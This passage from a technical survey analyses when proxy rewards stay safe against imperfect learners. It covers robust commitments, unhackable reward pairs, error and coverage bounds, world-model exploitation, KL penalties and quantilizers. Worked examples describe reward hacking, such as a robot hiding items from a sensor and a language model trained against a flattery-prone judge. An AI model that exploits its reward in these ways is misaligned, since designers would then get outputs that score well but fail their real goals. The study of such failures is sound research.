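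The designer needs every best response to be good for her, but there can be more than one. Wu and colleagues show that a unique best response is sometimes impossible. They remove one obstacle from their grid, which gives each route a twin that passes through the same rewarding squares. The learner earns the same from both twins under every possible bonus, so no bonus makes the best response unique. These ties are harmless because the designer also gets the same payoff from both twins.

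### Staying inside the region

Wu and colleagues' remedy starts from the set of bonuses under which a given policy is optimal. Returns are linear in the reward, so this set is a region with flat sides. On its boundary, another policy ties with the given one. An interior-point allocation is a choice of bonuses far enough inside the region that the policy stays optimal whenever the absolute changes to the bonuses sum to at most some margin $c$. The allocation is optimal if the designer's payoff from that policy equals the best optimistic value.

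In the grid example, the wanted route is optimal whenever the bonus is at least 1. If the budget were 1.5, the designer could spend all of it and have a margin of 0.5.

Their main model is motivated by a network defender who plants fake machines to lure an attacker away from real ones. The designer earns 1 for each visit to a state where she can place a bonus. Under this assumption, a positive margin rules out harmful ties. Suppose the wanted policy tied with another policy that visited the bonus states less often. If the designer lowered every bonus by the same tiny amount, the wanted policy would lose more than the other and would no longer be optimal. That contradicts the margin, so no such tie exists, and the pessimistic value equals the optimistic one.

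The margin also protects the designer when the learner misjudges the bonuses. If the learner's errors add up to less than $c$, the designer still gets her full payoff. In the grid, a learner that values a bonus of 1.5 at only 1.1 still takes the route she wants.

A third guarantee concerns a learner with softened choice, which takes worse actions with some probability instead of never. Such a learner maximises its return plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Call its policy $\pi_\tau$ and the wanted policy $\pi^*$. Then

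$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_\tau)\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac{2\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}\right)J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*).$$

Here $\tau$ measures how soft the learner's choice is, and when $\tau = 0$ the learner best-responds exactly. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The gap $b$ is the learner's best return minus the highest return of any deterministic policy that isn't a best response. It depends on the bonuses the designer chose.

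The proof uses the fact that the entropy terms of two policies differ by at most $2\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$, so the softened learner gives up at most that much return. Any policy is equivalent to a random mixture of deterministic ones, and putting a share of the mixture on inferior policies lowers the learner's return by at least $b$ times that share. The total share of inferior policies is therefore at most $2\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|/(b(1-\gamma))$. In the worst case, the designer gets nothing from that share and her full payoff from the rest.

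The bound is demanding. In an invented example with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, a softness of 0.001 guarantees the designer about 72% of her payoff. At a softness of 0.0036, the bound guarantees nothing, although her actual payoff may still be high.

### When a safe reward exists

An optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the designer can reach the best optimistic value without spending her whole budget. She can then use some of what is left to raise every bonus by the same small amount. This favours the policies she wants, which visit bonus states most often, and so breaks their ties with worse policies.

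Wu and colleagues also prove that if any allocation secures the best optimistic value however the learner breaks ties, then an optimal interior-point allocation exists. Intuitively, if every best response is good for the designer, she can reduce the bonuses slightly and the learner will still choose among the same policies, so she doesn't need the whole budget. In the original grid, only the full bonus of 1 reaches the optimistic value, so no allocation can guarantee that value however the learner breaks ties.

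These results depend heavily on the assumption that the designer's payoff comes from the states where she places bonuses. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which she cares about one square but can reward only another. Two routes lead to the rewarded square, and only one passes through the square she cares about. The learner is indifferent between the routes whatever the bonus. A bonus of 0.5 has a positive margin, but the designer may get either 1 or 0, depending on the route.

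The tidying example has this kind of tie. Any reward that depends only on how many items the camera still detects gives the same score to honest tidying and to hiding eight items under the sofa. A larger reward would raise both scores equally, so the designer needs a different sensor.

For an arbitrary true objective, Wu and colleagues require a margin in the whole reward function, at every state and action. This margin makes the best response unique, but they leave open when a designer who can adjust only part of the reward can achieve it.

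### Numerical tests

Wu and colleagues compared the maximum-margin reward with the standard mixed-integer program's reward on two grid worlds and an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take through a computer network. In each case the defender had a budget of 4 for decoys. The table gives her payoff against the worst policy within one millionth of the attacker's best return, and against an attacker with softened choice at $\tau=0.01$.

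| Test | Best optimistic value | Standard reward, worst near-tie | Maximum margin, worst near-tie | Standard reward, softened | Maximum margin, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10×10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

The difference is largest in the attack graph, where the defender loses nothing by using the safer reward. The standard program placed 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, leaving the rest of the budget unused. This was just enough if ties were broken in the defender's favour. The maximum-margin reward placed 2.667 and 1.333 on the two decoys and had a margin of 1.333. In the larger grid, the standard reward was already nearly safe, so a designer can't assume that it always fails.

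The margin stops helping once the learner is soft enough. At $\tau=0.1$ in the larger grid, the maximum-margin reward earned the defender only about 0.001, while a reward designed for that attacker would have earned 0.194. In the smaller grid, even the best reward earned only about 0.001 at $\tau=0.1$.

Computing the margin took 10 to 20 search steps on a laptop, with each step taking up to six minutes for the 36-square grid. Wu and colleagues consider this practical for their security problems, which are far smaller than the problems that arise in training a large model.

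If the designer can observe the learner, she may not need to know why it misses the optimum. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* infers the learner's reward from its behaviour and designs against that estimate. The method worked with simulated learners that planned too little or reacted too weakly, because it fits the estimate to what the learner does. Its theory still assumes an exact best response, so the evidence that it works with imperfect learners is limited to the kinds simulated.

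### Any response within δ of the best

Softened choice is a specific model of error, and real training may fail in other ways. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) assume only that the follower's response gives it a payoff less than $\delta$ below its best. The leader then plans for whichever of these responses is worst for her. This covers a follower that can't find the optimum, one that misreads the commitment, and a leader who is slightly wrong about the follower's preferences.

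Gan and colleagues also prove that the condition "less than $\delta$" guarantees that a best commitment always exists. If the condition were "at most $\delta$", the leader could again get arbitrarily close to a payoff that no commitment achieves.

In the small game, the leader can rule out Left only if Right gives the follower a payoff at least $\delta$ higher. She therefore plays Up with probability $(1-\delta)/2$ and gets $3.5-\delta/2$. If the follower may accept almost 0.1 less than its best payoff, she plays Up 45% of the time and gets 3.45.

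How much robustness costs depends on how strongly the leader can steer the follower. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap $\Delta$ as the largest margin by which she can make any action she likes the follower's favourite, with a suitable commitment for each action. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ below $\Delta$, the leader's robust payoff is at least

$$u_{\text{strong}}-\frac{\delta}{\Delta},$$

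where $u_{\text{strong}}$ is her payoff in the strong equilibrium. She can achieve this by mixing two commitments. One is the optimistic solution, and the other is the commitment that makes the desired response win by $\Delta$. Giving the second a weight of $\delta/\Delta$ makes the response win by at least $\delta$, and this mixture can cost her no more than the weight itself. With a gap of 0.2, a follower that may give up 0.05 costs her at most a quarter of the payoff scale.

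Once $\delta$ reaches $\Delta$, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly. In the small game, the gap $\Delta$ is 1. At $\delta=1$ the leader can still get 3 by always playing Down, but a follower willing to give up slightly more than 1 may choose any response. The most she can then guarantee is 2, her maximin value, by always playing Up.

Neither the optimistic solution nor the maximin solution is a reliable substitute for the robust commitment. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both fall at least 0.25 short of the robust payoff. Computing a robust commitment within $1/(2n)$ of the best is NP-hard, where $n$ is the number of follower actions, and the exact method takes time that grows like $2^n$. Their approximation method runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. If each deterministic policy in a decision process counts as one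 action, $n$ is enormous even for small problems.

Wu and colleagues connect their method to this model. Against a learner that may fall short by up to $\delta$, an optimal interior-point allocation keeps at least a share $1-\delta/b$ of the designer's payoff. This guarantee applies to a reward she has already computed, so she doesn't have to solve the harder problem to use it.

### Contracts under approximate best responses

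The problem becomes easier when the leader pays the follower for results. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a principal who sees only the outcome of an agent's action. She promises a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent may take any action whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below its best payoff, and she plans for the one that is worst for her.

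Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the principal's best payoff against an exact agent that breaks ties in her favour. Let $\mathrm{SW}$ be the largest surplus that any action creates, meaning its expected value to her minus its cost to the agent. With values and costs scaled between 0 and 1, her best robust payoff satisfies

$$\mathrm{OPT}-2\sqrt{\delta}+\delta\;\le\;\mathrm{OPT}(\delta)\;\le\;\max\{0,\ \mathrm{SW}-\delta\}.$$

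To reach the lower bound, the principal takes the ordinary optimal contract and adds a share $\sqrt\delta$ of her own remaining profit to the agent's payments. Suppose the agent takes an action that reduces this profit. It would have gained nothing by switching under the old contract, so it now loses at least $\sqrt\delta$ times the reduction. That loss has to stay below $\delta$, so the reduction is less than $\sqrt\delta$. The principal's profit is then at least $\mathrm{OPT}-\sqrt\delta$ before she pays out the share, and she keeps a fraction $1-\sqrt\delta$ of it. Multiplying the two gives the bound.

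The upper bound arises because the agent can do nothing, at no cost to itself and with no benefit to the principal. To rule this out, the principal must leave the agent a payoff of at least $\delta$.

A small error by the learner can therefore cause a large loss for the principal. At $\delta=0.01$, she may lose up to 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 1, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that in some problems the loss comes arbitrarily close to that bound. However, her payoff never drops suddenly as $\delta$ grows, and the bounds don't depend on an inducibility gap.

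The best robust contract is also easy to compute. Bacchiocchi and colleagues try every pair of actions, one as the agent's best response and the other as the worst response it might choose instead. For each pair, they solve a number of linear programs proportional to the number of actions. This works because a payment only moves money from one side to the other, so the contract doesn't change the surplus from each action. Ordering the actions by surplus divides the possible contracts into a few simple pieces, whereas a general Stackelberg game can have exponentially many.

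Sharing profit works only if the principal can pay according to what she values. A designer can't do this directly when her reward is only a proxy, because the profit she would share is her true objective.

All of these methods also need the complete policy set. The designer calculates the gap $b$, the inducibility gap and the list of responses within $\delta$ of the best from the policies or actions they know about. Unknown actions require different methods. In the tidying example, reward B without the time charge puts honest tidying 3 points ahead of the other two policies, so it seems safe against any learner that falls less than 3 points short of the optimum. But a robot that repeatedly carries one mug past the sensor would score higher still, and the designer could not have discovered this by calculating with the other three policies.

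## Can an imperfect reward be safe against every policy?

A designer who can't list the learner's policies would like a reward that is safe for any set of them. Almost every imperfect reward fails if she requires that a policy change never lower her true return when it raises the reward. But if she only wants to limit her loss, a reward that is nearly right in every state is enough, whatever policies the learner has.

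### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy $r$ and a true objective hackable on a policy set if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_r(\pi')>J_r(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no switch from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones, because training may stop short of the optimum or jump suddenly to very different behaviour.

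One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy reward is 1 for each. This pair of rewards is unhackable, because the proxy return rises only when the robot cleans more rooms, and cleaning more rooms always increases the true return, whichever rooms they are. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5.

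Some pairs of proxy and true reward are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise it. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, so a change of policy that raises the return under one never lowers it under the other. A useful unhackable proxy would be simpler than the true reward but neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

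### Why a coin toss is enough

No such proxy exists if the learner can toss a coin at the start to choose its policy. The tidying robot shows why. Reward B without the time charge gives 8 points to honest tidying, 5 to careless tidying and 0 to the exploit, while the true scores are 8, 5 and −10. Both rewards rank the three policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable on those three.

The robot could also tidy honestly with probability 0.7 and otherwise push everything under the sofa. This mixture earns 5.6 under the reward and 2.6 under the true objective, whereas careless tidying earns 5 under both. Switching from careless tidying to the mixture therefore raises the reward but lowers the true objective.

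The trick works whenever a policy sits at different heights on the two scales. Careless tidying is 62.5% of the way from the worst policy to the best under the reward, but 83% of the way under the true objective. Any mixture that gives the best policy a weight between those two figures beats careless tidying on one scale and loses to it on the other. To rule this out, every policy must sit at the same height on both scales, and then the two rewards rank all policies alike. (If the two rewards had no best policy in common, or no worst one, they would already be hackable.)

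### The geometric argument in two dimensions

A policy that depends only on the current state can't base its actions on an earlier coin toss. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues use a geometric proof, which an example with a robot and two rooms can illustrate.

The robot cleans the attic with probability $x$ and the kitchen with probability $y$, so each policy is a point in a square. Cleaning the attic is truly worth 1 and cleaning the kitchen 3, which makes the true return $x+3y$. The proxy assigns 1 to each room, so its return is $x+y$.

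At the centre of the square, the robot cleans each room half the time. The policies with the same true return as the centre lie on the line $x+3y=2$, and those with the same proxy return lie on the line $x+y=1$. These lines cross at the centre and divide the square into four wedges. Both returns are higher than at the centre in one wedge and lower in the opposite one. In each of the other two wedges, one return is higher and the other is lower. The point $(0.7,\,0.4)$ is in one of these two wedges, since its proxy return is 1.1 instead of 1 and its true return is 1.9 instead of 2.

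The wedges of disagreement disappear only if the two lines coincide. Then the returns rise either in opposite directions, which makes the pair hackable, or in the same direction, which makes the two rankings identical.

In a general decision process, the occupancy measure takes the place of the point $(x,y)$. Returns are linear in it, so the lines of equal return become flat surfaces. An unhackable proxy must still rank all policies as the true objective does. Suppose two policies have equal true returns, such as $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.3,\,0.3)$, which both earn 1.2. Their difference can be scaled down to fit in a small region around the centre where every point belongs to an available policy. Adding a tenth of the difference to the centre gives $(0.56,\,0.48)$, which has the same true return as the centre. Within this region, the two rewards must have the same surfaces of equal return, since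 otherwise they would disagree about policies in the wedge between the surfaces. The centre and the new point therefore have equal proxy returns, and by linearity so do the original two policies. Policies that tie under one reward then tie under the other, and since no preference is reversed, the rankings are the same. The proxy in the example does not meet this condition, because it gives the new point 1.04 and the centre 1.

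The theorem requires the policy set to contain an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The set of all randomised policies meets this condition. So does the set of policies whose return is within some small amount of the best, so the theorem still applies to a skilled learner. For example, if the robot goes from cleaning each room 95% of the time to cleaning the attic 97% of the time and the kitchen 94%, its proxy return rises from 1.90 to 1.91 but its true return falls from 3.80 to 3.79.

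The theorem may not apply to a real network. If the network has fewer parameters than the decision process has free action probabilities, it can represent only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible policies, which contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues use small examples to show that useful unhackable proxies exist on some infinite sets of this kind but not on others.

### Finite policy sets

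A finite policy set leaves gaps between policies, so the wedges of disagreement can be empty. If the set is finite and its occupancy measures do not all lie on a single line, every true objective has a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to that objective. Skalse and colleagues originally stated this theorem without the condition on occupancy measures, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the condition is needed.

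The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Along the way, every strict preference must become a tie before it reverses. The proxy is the reward at the first tie, where some policies have become tied but no preference has reversed. Suppose the two-room robot can clean nothing, the attic only, or both rooms, with true returns of 0, 1 and 4. Lowering the attic's reward from 1 to 0 gives proxy returns of 0, 0 and 3. This proxy no longer distinguishes the first two policies, but it reverses no preference.

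The extra condition matters for policies such as cleaning nothing, cleaning each room half the time, and always cleaning both. These lie on a line, so any reward gives the middle policy the average of the other two. If any two tie, all three do, and the reward is trivial.

Even without this problem, there may be little room to simplify a reward. Skalse and colleagues examined a decision process with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, exactly one pair of policies can be tied without making the reward trivial.

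A tie in proxy reward can also reduce the true reward the designer gets. If all three rooms are truly worth 1 and the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable on the deterministic policies. But the robot earns the full proxy reward whether or not it cleans the kitchen, so the designer's optimistic value is 3 and her pessimistic value is 2. A trivial reward is the extreme case, since it is unhackable but makes every policy optimal for the learner.

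### The best response can be good anyway

A hackable proxy can be safe in the game between designer and learner. The two-room proxy is hackable, but the learner's best response to it is to clean both rooms every time, which also maximizes the true reward. The proxy for the three-room robot with the valuable kitchen is hackable too, but the robot earns the most proxy reward by cleaning everything, which gives the designer the full 5.5. So unhackability isn't necessary for a good best response, and the example with the unrewarded kitchen shows that it isn't sufficient either.

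Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it includes policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training will rarely find. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. However, they also warn that a learner might find a simple policy of this kind early in training. This would lead the designer to trust the proxy, and the true return could then fall as training continued. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limits on the policy set or on the optimisation. The next section describes one such limit.

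Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to the designer's problem. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy visits. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that its repaired rewards meet the standard. The standard is modest, because a best response can beat the base policy and still fall far short of what the designer could have achieved.

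### A bound for every policy set

The designer can get a stronger guarantee by limiting the size of the proxy's errors. Suppose that the proxy return and the true return differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the learner could adopt. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $\pi_r$ the learner's best response. Then

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_r)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_r)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

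The outer steps use the error bound, once for each policy. The middle step holds because the learner chose $\pi_r$, so the proxy return of $\pi_r$ is at least that of $\pi^*$. The designer therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy in the set.

This argument does not depend on how many policies there are or what they do. It applies to every best response, so it also bounds the pessimistic value. If the learner falls short of the best proxy return by up to $\delta$, the middle step weakens by $\delta$ and the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon+\delta$. Unlike the robust commitments in the previous section, this guarantee needs no gap between the best response and other policies.

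The same steps apply to any two policies, so if the learner switches to one with a higher proxy return, the true return falls by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound limits the harm from such a switch, whereas the hackability theorem shows only that harmful switches exist.

To use the bound, the designer needs to convert a bound on the reward error into a bound on the return error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the best possible bound of this kind. If the proxy is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$ in each state and the transitions are correct, the discounted errors add up to at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ for any policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a per-step error of 0.01, the return is off by at most 1, so the designer loses at most 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

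The factor of two can't be improved. Suppose one policy has a true reward of 0.52 per step and another has 0.50, while the proxy assigns 0.51 to both. The proxy is never off by more than 0.01, but the learner may pick the worse policy. The designer then gets a return of 50 instead of 52, a loss of 0.02 per step, which is twice the proxy's error.

The raw size of the error can mislead because the units of a reward are arbitrary. Multiplying the true reward by ten creates a large error but changes no best response. The error can also be small between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, such as a tiny reward and its negative. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) standardises both rewards before measuring the distance between them. It first removes differences that never affect the ranking, such as a bonus on entering a state, cancelled by a penalty on leaving it, and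 then divides each reward by its overall size.

They prove that if the learner switches to any policy with at least as high a proxy return, the true loss, as a share of the range of true returns, is at most a constant times this distance. They also prove that, for any two rewards, some such switch causes a loss of at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random decision processes, one version of the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. The designer needs the true reward to calculate the distance, so it is more useful for studying reward-learning methods than for checking a particular proxy.

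### Errors in a world model

Some learners train in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts where each action leads. Such a learner can exploit errors in the simulator even if its reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the hackability theorem for world models. On any policy set that contains an open set, a non-trivial world model either ranks all policies as reality does or reverses the order of some pair.

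The earlier proof doesn't extend to errors in the transition probabilities, because returns are linear in the reward but not in those probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which the predicted and real returns rise most steeply. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change to the policy can raise one return and lower the other. If they agree throughout an open set of policies, they agree everywhere, and the two returns rank all policies the same way. The argument also covers errors in the reward.

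The result for finite policy sets has no such counterpart. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a task with three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so no inequivalent model exists, safe or not. The example is harmless for a designer because no simulator error can change the ranking. It remains open whether a simple condition covers finite sets in general.

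Small errors do much more damage in a world model than in a reward. In one of the examples, a learner receives a reward of 1 per step until it enters a state with no reward and no exit. One action is safe, the other has a 1% chance of leading to that state at each step, and the world model swaps the two. With $\gamma=0.99$, a learner that relies on this model picks the risky action and gets a return of about 50 instead of 100. A 1% error in the reward would have lowered its return by at most 2.

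Transition errors do more damage than reward errors because a wrong transition affects every later step. The worst disagreement grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the effect of reward errors grows linearly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates a safe horizon for any tolerance. If the transition probabilities are off by at most 1%, the effective horizon can't exceed 11 steps if the designer wants to rule out cases where both returns move by more than 1 in opposite directions.

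### Why a small average error is not enough

With the $2\varepsilon$ bound, the designer doesn't have to list policies, but does need a limit on the error in every state that a policy could reach, including states nobody has thought of. Reward A for the tidying robot is exact for honest and careless tidying but wrong by 20 points for the exploit, so $\varepsilon$ is 20 and the bound is useless. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions based on a uniform limit because they found that, in many realistic cases, a proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in certain states.

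Designers can usually measure only a proxy's average error on a dataset. Suppose a proxy is exactly right except in one state, where it gives 1 and the true reward is 0. If this state makes up one in 10,000 steps in the data, the average error is 0.0001, a hundredth of the per-step error in the earlier example. Suppose also that the best policy under the true reward earns 0.9 per step, for a return of 90 at $\gamma=0.99$. A learner that can quickly reach the faulty state and stay there gets a proxy return of almost 100 and a true return of almost 0. The designer loses about 90, compared with at most 2 in the earlier example.

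The occupancy measure shows where the guarantee breaks down. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$, and let $\eta$ be the average absolute error on the data. For any policy that visits only state-action pairs found in the data,

$$|J_r(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)|\;\le\;\left(\max_{s,a}\frac{m_\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\right)\eta.$$

The factor in brackets measures how much more often the policy visits a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data. For the policy that stays in the faulty state, the factor is about a million, so with an average error of 0.0001 the return can be off by 100, which is the whole scale.

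A guarantee for every learner has to use the largest such factor over the whole policy set, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines as all-policy coverage. One overlooked policy can raise it enormously. A guarantee based on average error therefore depends on the policy set, unlike the uniform bound. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this type for learned rewards. It also considers a pessimistic rule, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly. With that rule, the data need to cover only the best policy.

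With full coverage, a small enough average error does imply a small error everywhere. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in the rare state, the designer would need an average error of at most one millionth. This approach is unachievable for language models, because any particular long response has a probability far below one in 10,000.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a language model trained against a judge, another model that scores outputs in place of human experts. In the paper's simplified setting, the base model nearly always gives a good output with a true reward of 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the judge scores them above the good one. If bad outputs have a total probability of 0.001 and the judge gives them a score of 1, its mean squared error on samples from the base model is only 0.004.

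With a penalty of $\beta=0.1$ for moving away from the base model, the formula for the learner's response multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the trained model gives bad outputs 96% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound on the loss compared with training on the true reward. The bound is the variance of the judge's error times a coverage factor, divided by $2\beta$. Here the coverage factor is about 957 and the bound is about 19, which is too large to guarantee anything when true rewards lie between −1 and 0.

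The same failure occurs in experiments. Dandapanthula and colleagues used expert labels on typical base-model outputs to correct the judges for two tasks, one on writing clinical notes and one on flattery. Training against the corrected judges still led to reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues studied traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy broke the correlation and lowered the true return below the base policy's. In the traffic task, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive normally.

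More data won't help if the labels contain a consistent error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which an unpleasant state has a reward of −1 and leads to a rewarding state. The comparisons used for training connect all the states, but their labels reflect the rewards each state leads to as well as its own reward. The reward function that fits them best therefore makes the unpleasant state attractive in itself. For one choice of numbers, the optimal policy earns an average true reward of 0.75 per step, while the best response to the learned reward earns −1.

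## Does keeping the learner close to a known policy limit the damage?

Guarantees based on average error fail when a learner can visit rare, badly scored situations far more often than they appear in the data. A designer can try to prevent this by keeping the learner close to a reference policy whose behaviour she knows, such as a base language model. The impossibility theorem from the previous section still applies to policies near the reference policy, so some harmful changes remain possible. But the designer can limit how often exploits occur, including ones she has never thought of.

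### A cap on every response

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and $B$, and that the learner pays a penalty of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base model. In the earlier formula for its best response, the multiplier $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ on each base probability is at most $e^{B/\beta}$. The divisor $Z_r$ is the average multiplier over the base model's responses, and no multiplier is below 1, so $Z_r$ is at least 1. Therefore

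$$\rho_r(y)\;\le\;e^{B/\beta}\,\rho_{\text{base}}(y).$$

If the base model produces an exploit once in a million responses and $B/\beta$ is 5, the learner is at most 148 times as likely to produce it, so its probability is at most about 0.00015. If $B/\beta$ is 14, the factor is about 1.2 million and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no protection. In the worst case at that ratio, where the exploit gets a reward of $B$ and every other response gets zero, the learner would produce the exploit 55% of the time.

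The cap also applies to the total probability of any group of responses. The designer therefore needs only an estimate of how often the base model produces an exploit, not a list of exploits. If she can recognise exploits, she can estimate this by sampling. Finding none in three million responses would give her 95% confidence that the base model produces an exploit at most about once in a million responses.

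This also restores the guarantee based on average error. When $B/\beta$ is 5, a reward that is off by 0.0001 on average over the base model's responses is off by at most 0.015 on average over the learner's. The learner's average reward is at least as high as the base model's, so the learner's true value can be at most about 0.015 below the base model's.

The cap assumes that the learner plays an exact best response, and it weakens considerably if the learner falls even slightly short. A learner whose score is $\delta$ below the best can have a KL divergence of up to $\delta/\beta$ from the best response. With $B/\beta$ at 5, a learner that falls short by 0.4% of the reward range could give the exploit a probability of about 0.7%, nearly 50 times the cap.

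Applying the reward at every token weakens the cap further. Wang and colleagues prove that for such methods the KL divergence is at most $TB/\beta$, where $T$ is the maximum number of tokens. Each token can become up to $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely, and these factors multiply. If $B/\beta$ is 0.14, a 100-token response can become up to $e^{14}$ times as likely. In their tests, capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented reward hacking even at $1/\beta=2$, where the proof gives no useful protection. Something other than this bound must therefore explain the result.

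### Sampling from the top fraction

The exponential cap depends on the scale of the reward. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, which uses only the reward's ranking of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as picking at random from the top few percent of some distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ of the original distribution, ranked by reward, makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely, so it multiplies the expected damage by at most $1/q$. With the top 1%, the expected damage is at most 100 times the original, and a one-in-a-million exploit has a probability of at most 0.0001, however large its reward.

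Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that meet this limit on damage. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely, the best strategy is to make each of the top 1% of actions 100 times as likely, which brings their total probability to one.

The designer can get a similar cap through the choice of reward. If a share $q$ of the base model's responses earn the full reward $B$, then $Z_r$ is at least $q\,e^{B/\beta}$, and no response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. Even when $B/\beta$ is 14, the exploit's probability stays at or below 0.0001 as long as 1% of the base model's responses earn $B$. The threshold rewards described earlier work this way when enough responses clear the cutoff. The drawback is that the reward doesn't distinguish between responses in the top 1%.

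The bound on expected harm is useful only if the original distribution is safe enough. If an action causes a billion units of harm and a human would take it once in a million choices, the human's expected harm is already 1,000 units, and the quantilizer's could be 100,000. A quantilizer can also lose benefits that the reward leaves out when it discards the other 99% of actions, and the bound doesn't cover that loss.

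MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factors can multiply here too, so ten successive choices from the top 10% could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole policies in a decision process and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent chooses at random among states with a high observed reward. If 1,000 states qualify and ten of them are corrupt, it picks a corrupt one 1% of the time. A maximiser goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may well be corrupt. The random agent can therefore earn more true reward than the maximiser, even if it earns much less observed reward. Its guarantee can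 be much weaker in environments where it has to spend most of its time travelling between good states.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty offers much less protection if the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and almost no gain in true utility.

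Suppose the base model makes errors larger than $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A learner could shift its behaviour so that these errors occur with probability $10/t$. Each one adds more than $t$ to the reward, so the average reward rises by at least about 10.

| Size of error, $t$ | Base probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

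In the second row, the learner changes only one response in 100,000, so true utility hardly changes. The larger the error, the less often the learner has to produce it, and the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare the error originally was. If the probability of an error larger than $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both rows.

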